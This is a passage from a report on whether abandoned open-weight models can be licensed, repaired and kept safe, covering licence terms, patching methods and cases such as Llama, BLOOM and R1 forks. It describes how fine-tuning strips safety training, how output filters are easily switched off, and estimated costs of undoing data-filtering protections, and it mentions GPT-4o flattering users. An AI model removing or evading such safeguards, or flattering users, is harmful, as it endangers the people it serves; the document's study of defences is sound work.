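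The argument also depends on the organisation staying with one developer's models. If Moonshot stopped releasing Kimi, a company could repeat its fine-tuning on GLM or DeepSeek, as long as it had kept its training examples. Most users probably would, since a rival's newer model is likely to be better than anything they could make from the old one. Users would be stuck only if most developers stopped publishing competitive weights at about the same time. Lin and colleagues' argument is stronger in that case, because nobody outside the companies would have the materials to continue development.

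### Licences and the companies they exclude

A licence can forbid a fork that would be technically easy. The permissive MIT and Apache licences let outsiders change a model, sell it and offer it as a service. Voss notes that the French company Mistral uses Apache for Large 3, one of its main 2026 models, but keeps the training data private. Meta chose Apache for Muse Glimmer, according to the model card that arpecious reproduces for a derivative model in *Optime 30B*.

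Muse Spark Open has stricter terms. According to Riley, developers can adapt it or include it in their own software for free, but their products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open". Meta forbids its use for military purposes or in critical infrastructure. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. The table compares these terms with those that 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) describes for Chinese models.

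| Model | Who needs a separate agreement or permission |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash (MIT) | Nobody |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer (Apache) | Nobody |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies that host it for customers and have revenue above $20 million |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million, counting affiliates |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Companies that sell access to models, or coding and office assistants, and have revenue above $50 million, counting affiliates |
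| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Any company in either of those two businesses |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies whose product earns more than $20 million a year |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Anyone who uses it commercially |

Earlier conditions affected fewer companies. Llama 3.2's licence excluded those with more than 700 million monthly users, which only a handful have. The newer limits are low enough to cover every large cloud provider. Kimi K3's limit applies to a company's whole revenue, so a cloud company with billions in sales needs an agreement before it earns anything from K3, while a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from hosting models does not. Most smaller hosts earn too little to need one. SiliconFlow, which 虎嗅网 describes as China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025.

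These terms would matter more if the developer disappeared, because a large host needs someone to negotiate with, and a bankrupt or uninterested developer may not reply. In August 2026, Moonshot was discussing agreements for K3 with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and reportedly wanted up to 30% of the revenue. If Moonshot shut down before they signed, those companies would have no clear right to sell access to K3 or a corrected version of it, even though they are the ones best able to deliver a corrected model to many users at once. They might win a dispute, since courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights, but their lawyers would probably advise them to offer another model.

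Small companies, researchers and people running a model for themselves could mostly carry on. Kimi K3's licence exempts a company's internal use. Location can matter too. MiniMax's licence for its video model H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea, though organisations there can apply for permission.

虎嗅网 compares these restrictions with the licence changes at MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp. But those companies had already published nearly the same product under an open licence. Amazon could start OpenSearch from the last open version of Elasticsearch and lose almost nothing. Qwen3.8-Max has no earlier free version to go back to. A cloud company that can't agree terms for it can use Qwen3.8-27B under the Apache licence, but that model is smaller and weaker.

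## Can a safety fault in released weights be repaired, and would the repair reach users?

Outsiders can repair many faults in an open-weight model after its developer stops supporting it. Harmful behaviour that comes from the weights themselves is the hardest to repair. Researchers have reduced such behaviour in small models at little cost, but a second repair can partly undo the first. Nobody can push a corrected version to people who already have a copy.

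### Faults in the runtime, the accompanying files and the weights

A fault in the runtime is an ordinary software bug. In May 2024 the security company Wiz told the developers of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, that a malicious model hub could take over a server running it. The developers wrote a fix within hours and released it three days later. It protected users whatever model they ran and required no work from the models' developers. But about a month after the release, Wiz found many servers on the internet still running the old version.

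Weights also come with small text files that specify how the runtime should use them. A prompt template, for example, marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. When Microsoft put Phi-4 on Hugging Face in January 2025, these files specified the wrong marker for the end of a reply, and the template also had an error. Unsloth, a small company that makes fine-tuning software, found the mistakes and published corrected copies, and Microsoft adopted the corrections. Anyone can read such files, so the repair went much as it would have in LibreOffice.

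Other faults in these files are more dangerous. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists prompt templates hidden in software packages, tampered files that change how the runtime splits dangerous words into tokens, and code that runs as soon as someone loads the model.

The third kind of fault is in the weights. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, evaded questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors, or answered them with the government's position. A month later, Perplexity, an American AI search company, published R1 1776, a separate model it had made by training R1 further on about 40,000 prompts. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 was as good as R1 at mathematics and reasoning. An outsider would also use further training to repair a dangerous answer about chemistry, though people may disagree about whether political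 censorship is a safety fault.

### More safety training

Perplexity used the usual method, fine-tuning the model on good answers to requests it had handled badly. This works best with plenty of examples, but someone who has just discovered a fault may have only a handful. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on so few examples often swung back and forth or never settled on a solution.

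Circuit breaking, a more elaborate kind of safety training, tries to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge it already has. It trains adapters that scramble the model's internal calculations on dangerous text but leave them alone on ordinary text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied it to models with 6.9 billion weights. Circuit breaking greatly reduced the models' scores on a test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons, and it hardly affected their general abilities.

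However, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on encyclopedia articles that had nothing to do with weapons. A company that fine-tuned a repaired model for legal work could therefore undo the repair without meaning to or noticing.

Users can also remove safeguards on purpose by training a model further. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe methods for protecting open-weight models as immature for this reason. But a repair can still be worthwhile, because most users of an abandoned model do not want to make it more dangerous.

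### Fifty learned tokens in front of the prompt

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, designed a repair that leaves the weights unchanged. A model first turns each token of its input into a list of numbers. The patch is 50 extra lists that the runtime puts in front of every prompt. These lists don't correspond to any words. A training program adjusts them, as it would adjust weights, until the model's replies become safer.

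Each list for Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model with about 7 billion weights, has 4,096 numbers, so the patch contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers. That is about 0.003% of the model's number of weights. At 16 bits per number, the patch takes up 0.4 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the model.

Training the patch requires a second, safer model to imitate. The program first trains the patch on the safer model's replies. It then shows the patched model pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from each model, and trains it to prefer the safer reply. The safer model can come from a different developer, and the person making the patch needs only its replies. An outsider could therefore make such a patch for an abandoned model without the original training data.

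The table compares the patch with low-rank adapters on prompts that tend to draw toxic replies from Llama-2-7B.

| Repair | Numbers trained | Fall in toxicity score | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of 50 tokens | 0.2 million | 69% | 2.5% |
| Small adapter (rank 1) | 2.5 million | 69% | 22.5% |
| Larger adapter (rank 16) | 40 million | 73% | 24% |

A maintainer can add an adapter to the weights once and avoid the delay, so the difference in running time matters less than it seems. But users would then have to download the whole model again. The patch's main advantage is that it is small enough to send to everyone.

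Arif and colleagues also tested patches that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, using quantised versions of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The patched models resisted such requests about as well as the safer models they had learned from. All of these models are far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The method also needs a runtime that can insert the extra lists, and people who use a simple desktop program may not have one.

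### Two repairs at once

Software maintainers usually make more than one repair. LibreOffice's developers make thousands of commits a year, and nearly all of those changes have to work together in one program. Arif and colleagues tried to combine only two patches for Llama-2-7B, one against toxic language and one against gender bias. Lower numbers are better in both columns of the table.

| Patch | Toxic rate | Gender-bias score |
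|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch | 43% | 0.70 |
| Bias patch | 0%, but with much worse text | 0.01 |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 0.60 |
| A second patch trained to work behind the toxicity patch | 83% | 0.15 |
| The toxicity patch, trained further against bias | 58% | 0.03 |

Averaging the two patches removed all the improvement in toxicity. The best method was to train the finished toxicity patch further against bias while mixing in some of the old toxicity examples, but the toxic rate still rose from 43% to 58%.

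These results don't support Arif and colleagues' claim that their patches can be combined. Each one works like a software patch only when used alone. A maintainer who discovers a new fault every month would probably have to keep all the old training examples and train a new patch on the full set each time.

### Edits to particular weights

Hsu and colleagues tried to repair models more as a programmer would, by locating a fault and changing only what causes it. Suppose a model completes a sentence about an immigrant with an insult. Their system, FORGE, has the model write the sentence and measures how toxic the text is after each word. When the score crosses a limit, FORGE removes the last few words one at a time to find which contributes most to the score. It then tries other words in that place and sorts them into toxic and acceptable.

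FORGE next changes some weights so that an acceptable word scores higher than the toxic ones. One of its two methods changes the model's final matrix, which has a row of numbers for every word the model can write. To score a word, the model multiplies that word's row by a list of numbers representing the text so far and adds up the results. It then writes the word with the highest total.

In a simplified example, the list for the sentence is (2, 1). The insult's row is (1.5, 1.1), so its total is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.1 = 4.1. The row for the harmless word "neighbour" is (1.3, 1.0), so its total is 3.6, and the model writes the insult. Raising the first number in the row for "neighbour" from 1.3 to 1.6 brings its total to 4.2, so the model writes "neighbour" instead.

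This arithmetic is exact, so FORGE can prove that the model will produce the acceptable word after that particular text. But the model uses the same row whenever it scores "neighbour" as a possible next word, so the word also becomes more likely in some sentences that needed no correction. The real edits change many rows together, which spreads the effects further. The proof also doesn't cover the same request in different words.

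After each edit, FORGE has the model write the sentence again and undoes the edit if the toxicity has gone up. Hsu and colleagues report that, across five open models, FORGE reduced toxicity and bias more than fine-tuning did and made the models only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. FORGE also worked with only a few bad examples, which would suit someone who has just found a fault.

*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) builds on experiments in which one language model inspected and changed another's weights, so maintainers may be able to automate some repairs. However, it warns that an edit can restore the desired behaviour and still change unrelated answers. It also cites earlier research in which methods for locating a fact in a model were poor at predicting where an edit would work.

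### Filters around the model

A filter checks the text going into or out of a model, so the same filter can work with the original model, a quantised copy and most derivatives. That makes it the easiest safety patch for an outsider to share.

People who run a model themselves can leave the filter out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters as valuable to release alongside open weights but trivial to turn off. Filters are more useful at a hosting company, whose customers can't remove them. A business that wants to protect its own users also has good reason to leave its filter on.

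### Why a repair needs testing

Nobody can tell what a change to the weights will do by reading it, so a maintainer has to run the model to find out whether a repair worked. FORGE records which prompt and word led to each edit, but this only helps if the maintainer later wants to undo the edit.

She needs to check at least four things:

1. The harmful behaviour has gone, including when users phrase the request differently or spread it over several messages.
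2. The model still answers harmless questions on the same subject. A model that refuses all chemistry questions would pass a test that contained only dangerous ones.
3. It is still as good at unrelated work, such as writing code or translating.
4. It has no new faults.

Changing a model can cause new faults in behavior the change wasn't meant to affect. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were fine-tuned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A maintainer who tested only the code these models wrote would have missed this.

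A good score can also be misleading. The bias patch for Llama-2-7B appeared to eliminate toxic language as well, but Arif and colleagues attribute this to a sharp fall in the quality of the model's writing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers on a standard multiple-choice test of biology knowledge gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had to remove the questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone.

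Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt. Arif and colleagues used 320 harmful requests in one of their tests. Suppose a repaired model refuses all 320 but would still answer a fraction p of all such requests. The chance of a perfect score is then:

(1 − p)³²⁰

If p is 0.94%, this comes to about 5%, so a model that fails on nearly one request in a hundred can still pass. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but an attacker looks for requests that nobody tested.

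*REPAIR* (2025), which introduces another method of editing weights, recommends logging and reviewing every edit, and testing for side effects as well as the intended change. It also warns that an imprecise edit may affect some groups of users more than others, which an average score would hide.

### How a repair reaches other copies

Suppose Alibaba has stopped supporting Qwen3.8-27B, and a university group trains it to refuse an oddly phrased request for a poison recipe. The group can't replace the files on Alibaba's page, so it uploads the corrected model to Hugging Face under its own name. People with quantised copies or fine-tuned derivatives have to hear about the repair, and then somebody has to redo the quantisation or fine-tuning from the corrected weights.

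Quantising can damage a repair. David Bau's research group at Northeastern University tested a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The full-size model answered questions about censored subjects, but some of the refusals came back in a quantised copy. Whoever converts a repaired model therefore has to test the repair again.

Alibaba could have delivered the repair more easily by replacing the files on its own page. Hugging Face's standard software checks for newer files when it loads a model, so many programs would have downloaded the correction automatically. But careful companies set the software to use one fixed version, because a model that changes without warning can break their products.

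*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models and found that about 41% of changes to weight files were reflected in neither the model's name nor its documentation. In software, users can usually tell from a version number such as 4.1.17 that a release contains only small fixes. Hugging Face has no official system of this kind, and the study found 148 ways of naming models. Some developers did distinguish major from minor versions, but the two didn't differ significantly in the kinds of changes they contained. A user therefore can't tell from the name whether a new version is an urgent safety repair or an experiment.

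Developers also often publish a new version on a separate page, so a program that requests the old model keeps getting it, even if it checks for updates every day.

### Warnings that do not reach the people who use a model

The best evidence on whether users act on warnings concerns a fault in how people store weights. Many older models use a Python format called pickle, which lets an attacker hide harmful commands that the computer runs while loading the file. Converting the file to SafeTensors, a newer format that stores only the numbers, fixes this.

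*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged for this and similar problems. Of these, 3,757 (22%) still appeared in at least one public GitHub project. The coding patterns examined showed no sign that programmers had checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it.

One of the flagged models, which classifies text as positive or negative, appeared in 449 projects. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 derivatives, but only four used SafeTensors. The other 20 kept the old format, although converting a file is far easier than retraining a model.

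These numbers don't show how many people ignored a warning. Some of the code may be older than the warnings or no longer in use, and the most frequently mentioned model is a harmless-sounding test file from Hugging Face itself. But Nguyen and colleagues show that a warning on a model's own page has little effect on the derivatives and programs that already depend on the model. A flaw in the weights would probably spread even less visibly, because a scanner can recognise a risky file format but can't tell whether a model will explain how to make a poison.

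### Hosted models that a developer can roll back

A company that runs a model on its own servers has none of these problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Users didn't have to install anything and couldn't have kept the faulty version.

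Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI also released in 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could remove it from Hugging Face, which would make it harder to find, but could not remove it from the computers that already have it. Anyone with a copy could also upload it again.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can replace the weights or add a filter for all its customers in a day, even if the original developer has disappeared. But each host decides for itself whether to make the change, and a customer who dislikes it can move to another host that still runs the old version.

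### Apertus and its six-monthly updates

The fully open Swiss model mentioned earlier is Apertus, developed by two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Unusually, its developers ask users to keep checking for corrections.

A commenter in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes the first version's use policy, which promised a file of hashes for removing personal data from the model's answers. A hash is a short code that a program computes from text. The same text always gives the same hash, but it is usually hard to work out the text from the hash. If a woman asked the developers to delete her home address, they could add its hash to the file. A filter on each user's computer would hash parts of the model's answers and remove anything that matched. The developers wouldn't have to publish the addresses people wanted to hide.

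The filter could have corrected every copy, including derivatives, without changing any weights, but it never seems to have appeared. On the page for the first version, *Apertus 70B 2509*, Swiss AI advised users to download the filter every six months but added that none was available.

The developers released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The model's page, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, still offers no filter. Instead, Swiss AI says it will try to deal with deletion requests by removing the information from its training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year. It strongly advises users to download the new weights every six months. On that schedule, the next release is due by about January 2027.

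New weights are a much bigger update than a file of hashes. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and takes up about 140 gigabytes, and people have to remake any quantised copies or derivatives. The new weights may not solve the problem. The developers made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further, so if version 1.0 had learned the woman's address, leaving it out of the new data might not remove it. Version 1.0 is less likely to have learned the address because the developers train their models in ways meant to prevent them from memorising personal data.

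The advice also doesn't accompany the model when people redistribute it. Anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 from the official page must accept the use policy and share an email address, so the developers may be able to warn those users about an urgent fault. But the forum commenter points out that people can redistribute the first version under the Apache licence, and that recipients don't have to accept the policy.

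An outsider has published a text-only version of Apertus 1.5, *Apertus 1.5 8B*. Apertus 1.5 needed specially modified runtimes when it came out, but the text-only version works with the usual ones, including llama.cpp. This is useful adaptive maintenance, but users of the text-only version will get the next official correction only if someone converts the model again.

### Protection built in before release

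A developer can avoid some of this by making the model safer before release. O'Brien and colleagues did so by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learned it. Unlike a later patch, this protection is in every copy from the start, and nobody has to maintain it.

They first searched the training data for documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. About 8% of the documents in the main stage of training did. The strictest version of their method removed all of these. Another version used a small model to check whether some of them were about biological threats, so that harmless biology could stay. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training required. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text.

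The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but no worse on everything else. They resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens. Models with safeguards that the team had added after training lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, which had ruined circuit breaking, did not weaken the filtered models' protection. A company could therefore adapt a filtered model to its own work without accidentally removing the protection.

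Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data and the skill to use it could still remove the protection for less than $100 of computing. They also filtered information about viruses out of the training data for models that predict the properties of proteins. Further training restored the lost ability in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights, for about $80. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect larger models better.

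Researchers are trying to make the protection stronger. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical texts from the training data and also trained the model to be bad at predicting them. Ordinary training adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and their method reverses that adjustment when the text is medical. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up on medicine as one protected by filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the models of O'Brien and colleagues, removing the protection would still cost no more than about $2,000, which might put off a casual user but not an organised group.

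Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking reduced this, but none of the defences they tested withstood further training combined with such passages.

Filtering training data works for some faults and not for others. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a whole field of science can make a lasting difference, but filtering does little about simpler tendencies such as toxic language. They also cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers can filter out only the dangers they know about when they train the model. If someone discovers a new fault two years after the release, when the developer has moved on, users will depend on repairs that outsiders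 can make.

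## What has happened when developers dropped or withdrew open-weight models?

In the best-known cases, other people kept copies of the model available but rarely fixed its faults. People starting new projects mostly chose a newer model, while many existing programs continued to use the old one unchanged. Image models are the main exception, because hobbyists and researchers spent years correcting and extending them.

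### How much maintenance models receive

On Hugging Face, every model has its own repository, so each upload of weights or correction to the description counts as a commit. In *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) collected the records of more than 380,000 models in November 2023. They described each model by six numbers and used k-means to sort the models into two groups. This method starts with two guessed centres, assigns each model to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its models, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

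| Average for the group | High maintenance | Low maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 62,818 (16.4%) | 319,477 (83.5%) |
| Commits | 28.7 | 3.0 |
| Commits per month | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Days between commits | 8.0 | 61.2 |
| Longest gap, in days | 170.7 | 255.9 |
| Authors | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Discussions closed | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The 16.4% doesn't measure how many models are well maintained, because the researchers asked for two groups and the program had to put the busier models in one of them, however little work they received. Some of that activity is also automatic, because certain training programs upload the weights after every step and can add hundreds of commits before anyone uses the model.

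Half of all models had three commits or fewer, and the median time between commits was 27 minutes. Many developers apparently upload a model in one sitting and never come back to it. Some may have continued their work on a separate page, which would make the old page look more neglected than the project was.

Castaño and colleagues also sorted 2.76 million commits by their messages. About 89% were perfective, 6% adaptive and 2.5% corrective. The examples of corrective commits include fixing a typo and repairing sample code in a model's instructions, so corrections to what a model does must be rarer still. However, if a developer replaced faulty weights and wrote the message "update pytorch_model.bin", the commit would count as perfective, so this method probably missed some real repairs.

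### How quickly users move on

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, a total of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of the downloads.

Even popular models tend to lose people's attention. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, describe "nomadic communities" that gather around a model and then leave. As Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025) summarise the pattern in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, people try out and discuss a model intensely when it appears, then move to the next one. They mostly ask for documentation, help or wider access and seldom offer improvements. LibreOffice's founders had worked on the same code for years before they forked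 it. Few models keep a community that long, though Choksi and colleagues did find some persistent communities.

Download records show both kinds of model. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, compare each model with others of similar size at the same age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads after a number of days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size after the same number of days

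MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model, scored 4.16 a week after its release but only 0.78 after 90 days, because other models of its size had gained downloads faster by the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19.19 after a week and 20.31 after 180 days.

Download counts are a poor guide to how long people use a model. Longpre and colleagues point out that automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. The runtime vLLM, for example, downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run their tests. To avoid counting these downloads, the researchers ignored models more than a year old in their main analysis. That gives a better picture of which new models are popular, but discards most of the evidence about people who stay with an old one.

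Many users don't get their copy of a model from its developer. A group called lmstudio-community converts other developers' models for LM Studio, a desktop program. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the group had 16.4% of the downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. Many people would therefore depend on such groups to pass on any correction.

### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

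Meta's Llama is the largest family of open-weight models that a developer has stopped extending. Meta released the first version in February 2023, and by Lambert and Brand's count, Llama was the base for 44% of new derivatives in August 2024. The next major version, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 and disappointed many of the people building on Llama. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise some benchmark scores, and that the downloadable version did worse. Meta also delayed Behemoth, its largest planned open model, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025).

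On 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4, Meta introduced a new model, Muse Spark, and kept its weights private. *Life After Llama* notes that it was Meta's first AI model in that time and the first product of its new Superintelligence Labs. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes "a ground-up overhaul" of Meta's AI work. Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its basic training methods, and said the new ones could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. Meta would therefore have had little reason to keep improving Llama.

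Meta did not withdraw the old models. When the news site VentureBeat asked whether Llama development had ended, a spokesperson answered, "Our current Llama models will continue to be available as open source." WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, quotes the reply and notes that it doesn't mention future Llama models. It also includes no promise to fix the existing ones.

Meta's retreat from open weights lasted only a few months. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a set of models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay arguing that American open models should be the best in the world. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the company may also have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell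 short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Lambert thinks it is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. Meta had already moved on to version 1.3 by then, and had announced a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, a few days earlier. Meta arranged for hosting companies such as Together AI, Fireworks and Groq to offer the open model from the first day.

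The new models are replacements for Llama and don't improve the copies people already have. They also don't suit all of Llama's users. The most downloaded Llama models have between 1 and 8 billion weights, whereas Muse Spark Open has 816 billion and the Muse Glimmer model that Lambert mentions has 30 billion. Alibaba's Qwen family has closer substitutes for someone who runs a small Llama model on a cheap computer.

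### What became of Llama's code and safety tools

By June 2026 Meta had archived two of its Llama repositories on GitHub, llama3 and codellama, which made them read-only. The reason appears to be reorganization rather than abandonment. According to a notice in the llama3 repository, Meta merged several repositories when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and told developers to use the new ones. Three of the main new repositories, which contain the models' basic utilities, worked examples, and a set of safety tools called Purple Llama, were still open in June 2026.

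Meta still offered one of its filters in August 2026. Its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two small models, with 86 million and 22 million weights, that label text as benign or malicious. They check for attempts to bypass a model's safety training and for hidden instructions in documents that a model reads. Each can read only 512 tokens at once, so a company has to split longer text and check each section.

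Meta built the filter for Llama 3 and Llama 4 and released it in April 2025. Its page still describes it as new and lists no later version, so the filter may miss tricks people have invented since. Meta recommends training it further on examples from a company's own application. An outsider could use the same method to keep the filter up to date without changing Llama's weights.

Another piece of Llama software continued after its connection to the models ended. Meta started Llama Stack as a standard way to build applications around Llama. Red Hat's *Why do we really need Llama Stack* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Groq among the project's contributors. The developers later renamed it OGX because the old name made people think it worked only with Llama, although it could already connect to 23 services that run models. The change affected 1,696 files, but programs that contacted the server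 over a network needed no code changes. Red Hat, which ships the software to its customers, wrote instructions for switching in *Llama Stack to OGX migration*.

OGX resembles LibreOffice in having a new name, several companies contributing and a distributor moving its customers to it. But it survived by becoming useful to people who don't run Llama. The runtime llama.cpp did the same. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in 2023 to run the first Llama on an ordinary computer, and people now use it for most open-weight models.

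No outside group appears to have taken over the Llama weights in this way, though many have built on them. NVIDIA reworked several Llama 3 models to run faster and reason better, and DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 to imitate its own R1. Each company made a separate product, and neither took responsibility for correcting the original or for other people's derivatives. NVIDIA has since moved away from Llama too, and its Nemotron 3 models use their own design.

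### How much people still use Llama

Lambert and Brand counted 476 million downloads of Llama models and 942 million of Qwen models by March 2026. Qwen had overtaken Llama only in September 2025, when each had about 325 million. Llama therefore gained about 152 million downloads in six months, or 25 million a month, although Meta had released no new Llama models since spring 2025.

The same report lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size groups as of May 2026. Llama models fill 16 of the 70 places.

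| Weights | Llama models in the top ten | Most downloaded Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0 | |
| 1–5 billion | 3 | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, 68.6 million |
| 7–9 billion | 4 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | 2 | Llama 3.2 11B Vision, 17.9 million |
| 50–100 billion | 5 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | 0 | |
| Over 250 billion | 2 | Llama 3.1 405B, 20.6 million |

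These are lifetime totals, which favour older models, and they include some automated tests. But all 16 belong to Llama 2 or Llama 3. Users stayed with the versions they liked and largely ignored Llama 4, the last one Meta published.

Developers have moved new work from Llama to other models. Llama's share of new derivatives had fallen from 44% to 11% by February 2026, while Qwen's had reached 69%. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosting companies, Llama handled 37.4% of the open-model text in January 2025 and apparently none by that August. The August figure exaggerates the fall, because OpenRouter supplied data only for the ten most used open models of each month, and Llama may just have dropped out of the top ten.

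### Two models that developers took down

Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and removed it within about a day. They said they had forgotten to run a test for toxic output that Microsoft required, and that they would put the model back after testing it, but they never did. People had already copied the two versions that were online, the larger with 141 billion weights, and uploaded them to Hugging Face again. The Apache licence allowed this, and hosting companies kept selling access to the larger version for months.

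Nobody had reported a specific fault in WizardLM-2, but it lacked a test that anyone with a copy and enough hardware could have run. Even so, people used the same untested files, and no corrected version became well known. Most people soon had less reason to test or correct the model, since Meta released Llama 3 three days after WizardLM-2.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from written descriptions. The American company Runway released it in October 2022 and deleted it from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, along with its other models there. Runway gave no public reason. People who already had the files could keep using them, but many programs were set to download them from Runway's page and no longer could. Other people uploaded copies within days, and developers changed the address in their programs.

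The copies were widely downloaded. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, two pages with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in their names received 2.4% and 1.1% of all downloads. Both are presumably re-uploads, since the original dates from 2022. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek's R1, which led the ranking with 2.8%.

Hugging Face users thus provided the same Stable Diffusion files from somewhere else, roughly as a Linux distribution does when an upstream website disappears. But each program's developer had to switch to the new copy separately, and the copy had all the faults of the original model.

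### BLOOM after its makers went home

BigScience, the collaboration that made BLOOM, drew people from 250 organisations, according to Linåker and colleagues. Hugging Face coordinated it, and the French government provided time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The model has 176 billion weights and can write in 46 human languages. BLOOM had no company behind it, and work on it stopped because the collaboration, which the organisers had planned to last a year, had finished.

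BLOOM got more attention than most models. Castaño and colleagues counted 108 commits to its page from 22 people by late 2023, and only one of the hundred most popular models had more. Some BigScience members also trained BLOOM to follow instructions and released the result as BLOOMZ. Two American companies, SambaNova and Together, later made a version for conversation.

None of this work could fix BLOOM's main weakness, which was too little training. It was trained on about 366 billion tokens, or roughly two per weight. Research published a few months before its release had suggested that about twenty tokens per weight would make better use of the same computing power. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 did better than BLOOM on common English tests at a fraction of its size. Anyone who could afford to train BLOOM for much longer could train a smaller, better model instead, and developers did so. Several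 BigScience members later joined BigCode, a similar collaboration that made models for programming.

Anyone can still download BLOOM from Hugging Face. Although its data and code were public and many people understood it, people didn't maintain it, because they had better models to use.

### Retrained versions of DeepSeek's R1

For its users, Perplexity's R1 1776 was effectively a fork of DeepSeek's R1. It had a new name and a different owner, and it removed the Chinese government's censorship, which DeepSeek had no intention of removing. In April 2025, Microsoft released a second fork, MAI-DS-R1, which it had trained on several hundred thousand examples to answer questions on censored subjects and give fewer harmful answers.

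DeepSeek kept developing R1 and released an improved version, R1-0528, in May 2025. It has replaced its main models several times since. To keep up, Perplexity and Microsoft would have had to repeat their training on each new version, but neither company appears to have done so for R1-0528. Perplexity stopped offering R1 1776 to its developer customers on 1 August 2025, less than six months after publishing it. The company said the model had fallen behind newer ones and directed customers to another of its models.

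The weights of both forks are still available to download. People can still get a version of R1 that answers questions about Chinese politics, but it has only the abilities of a model from January 2025.

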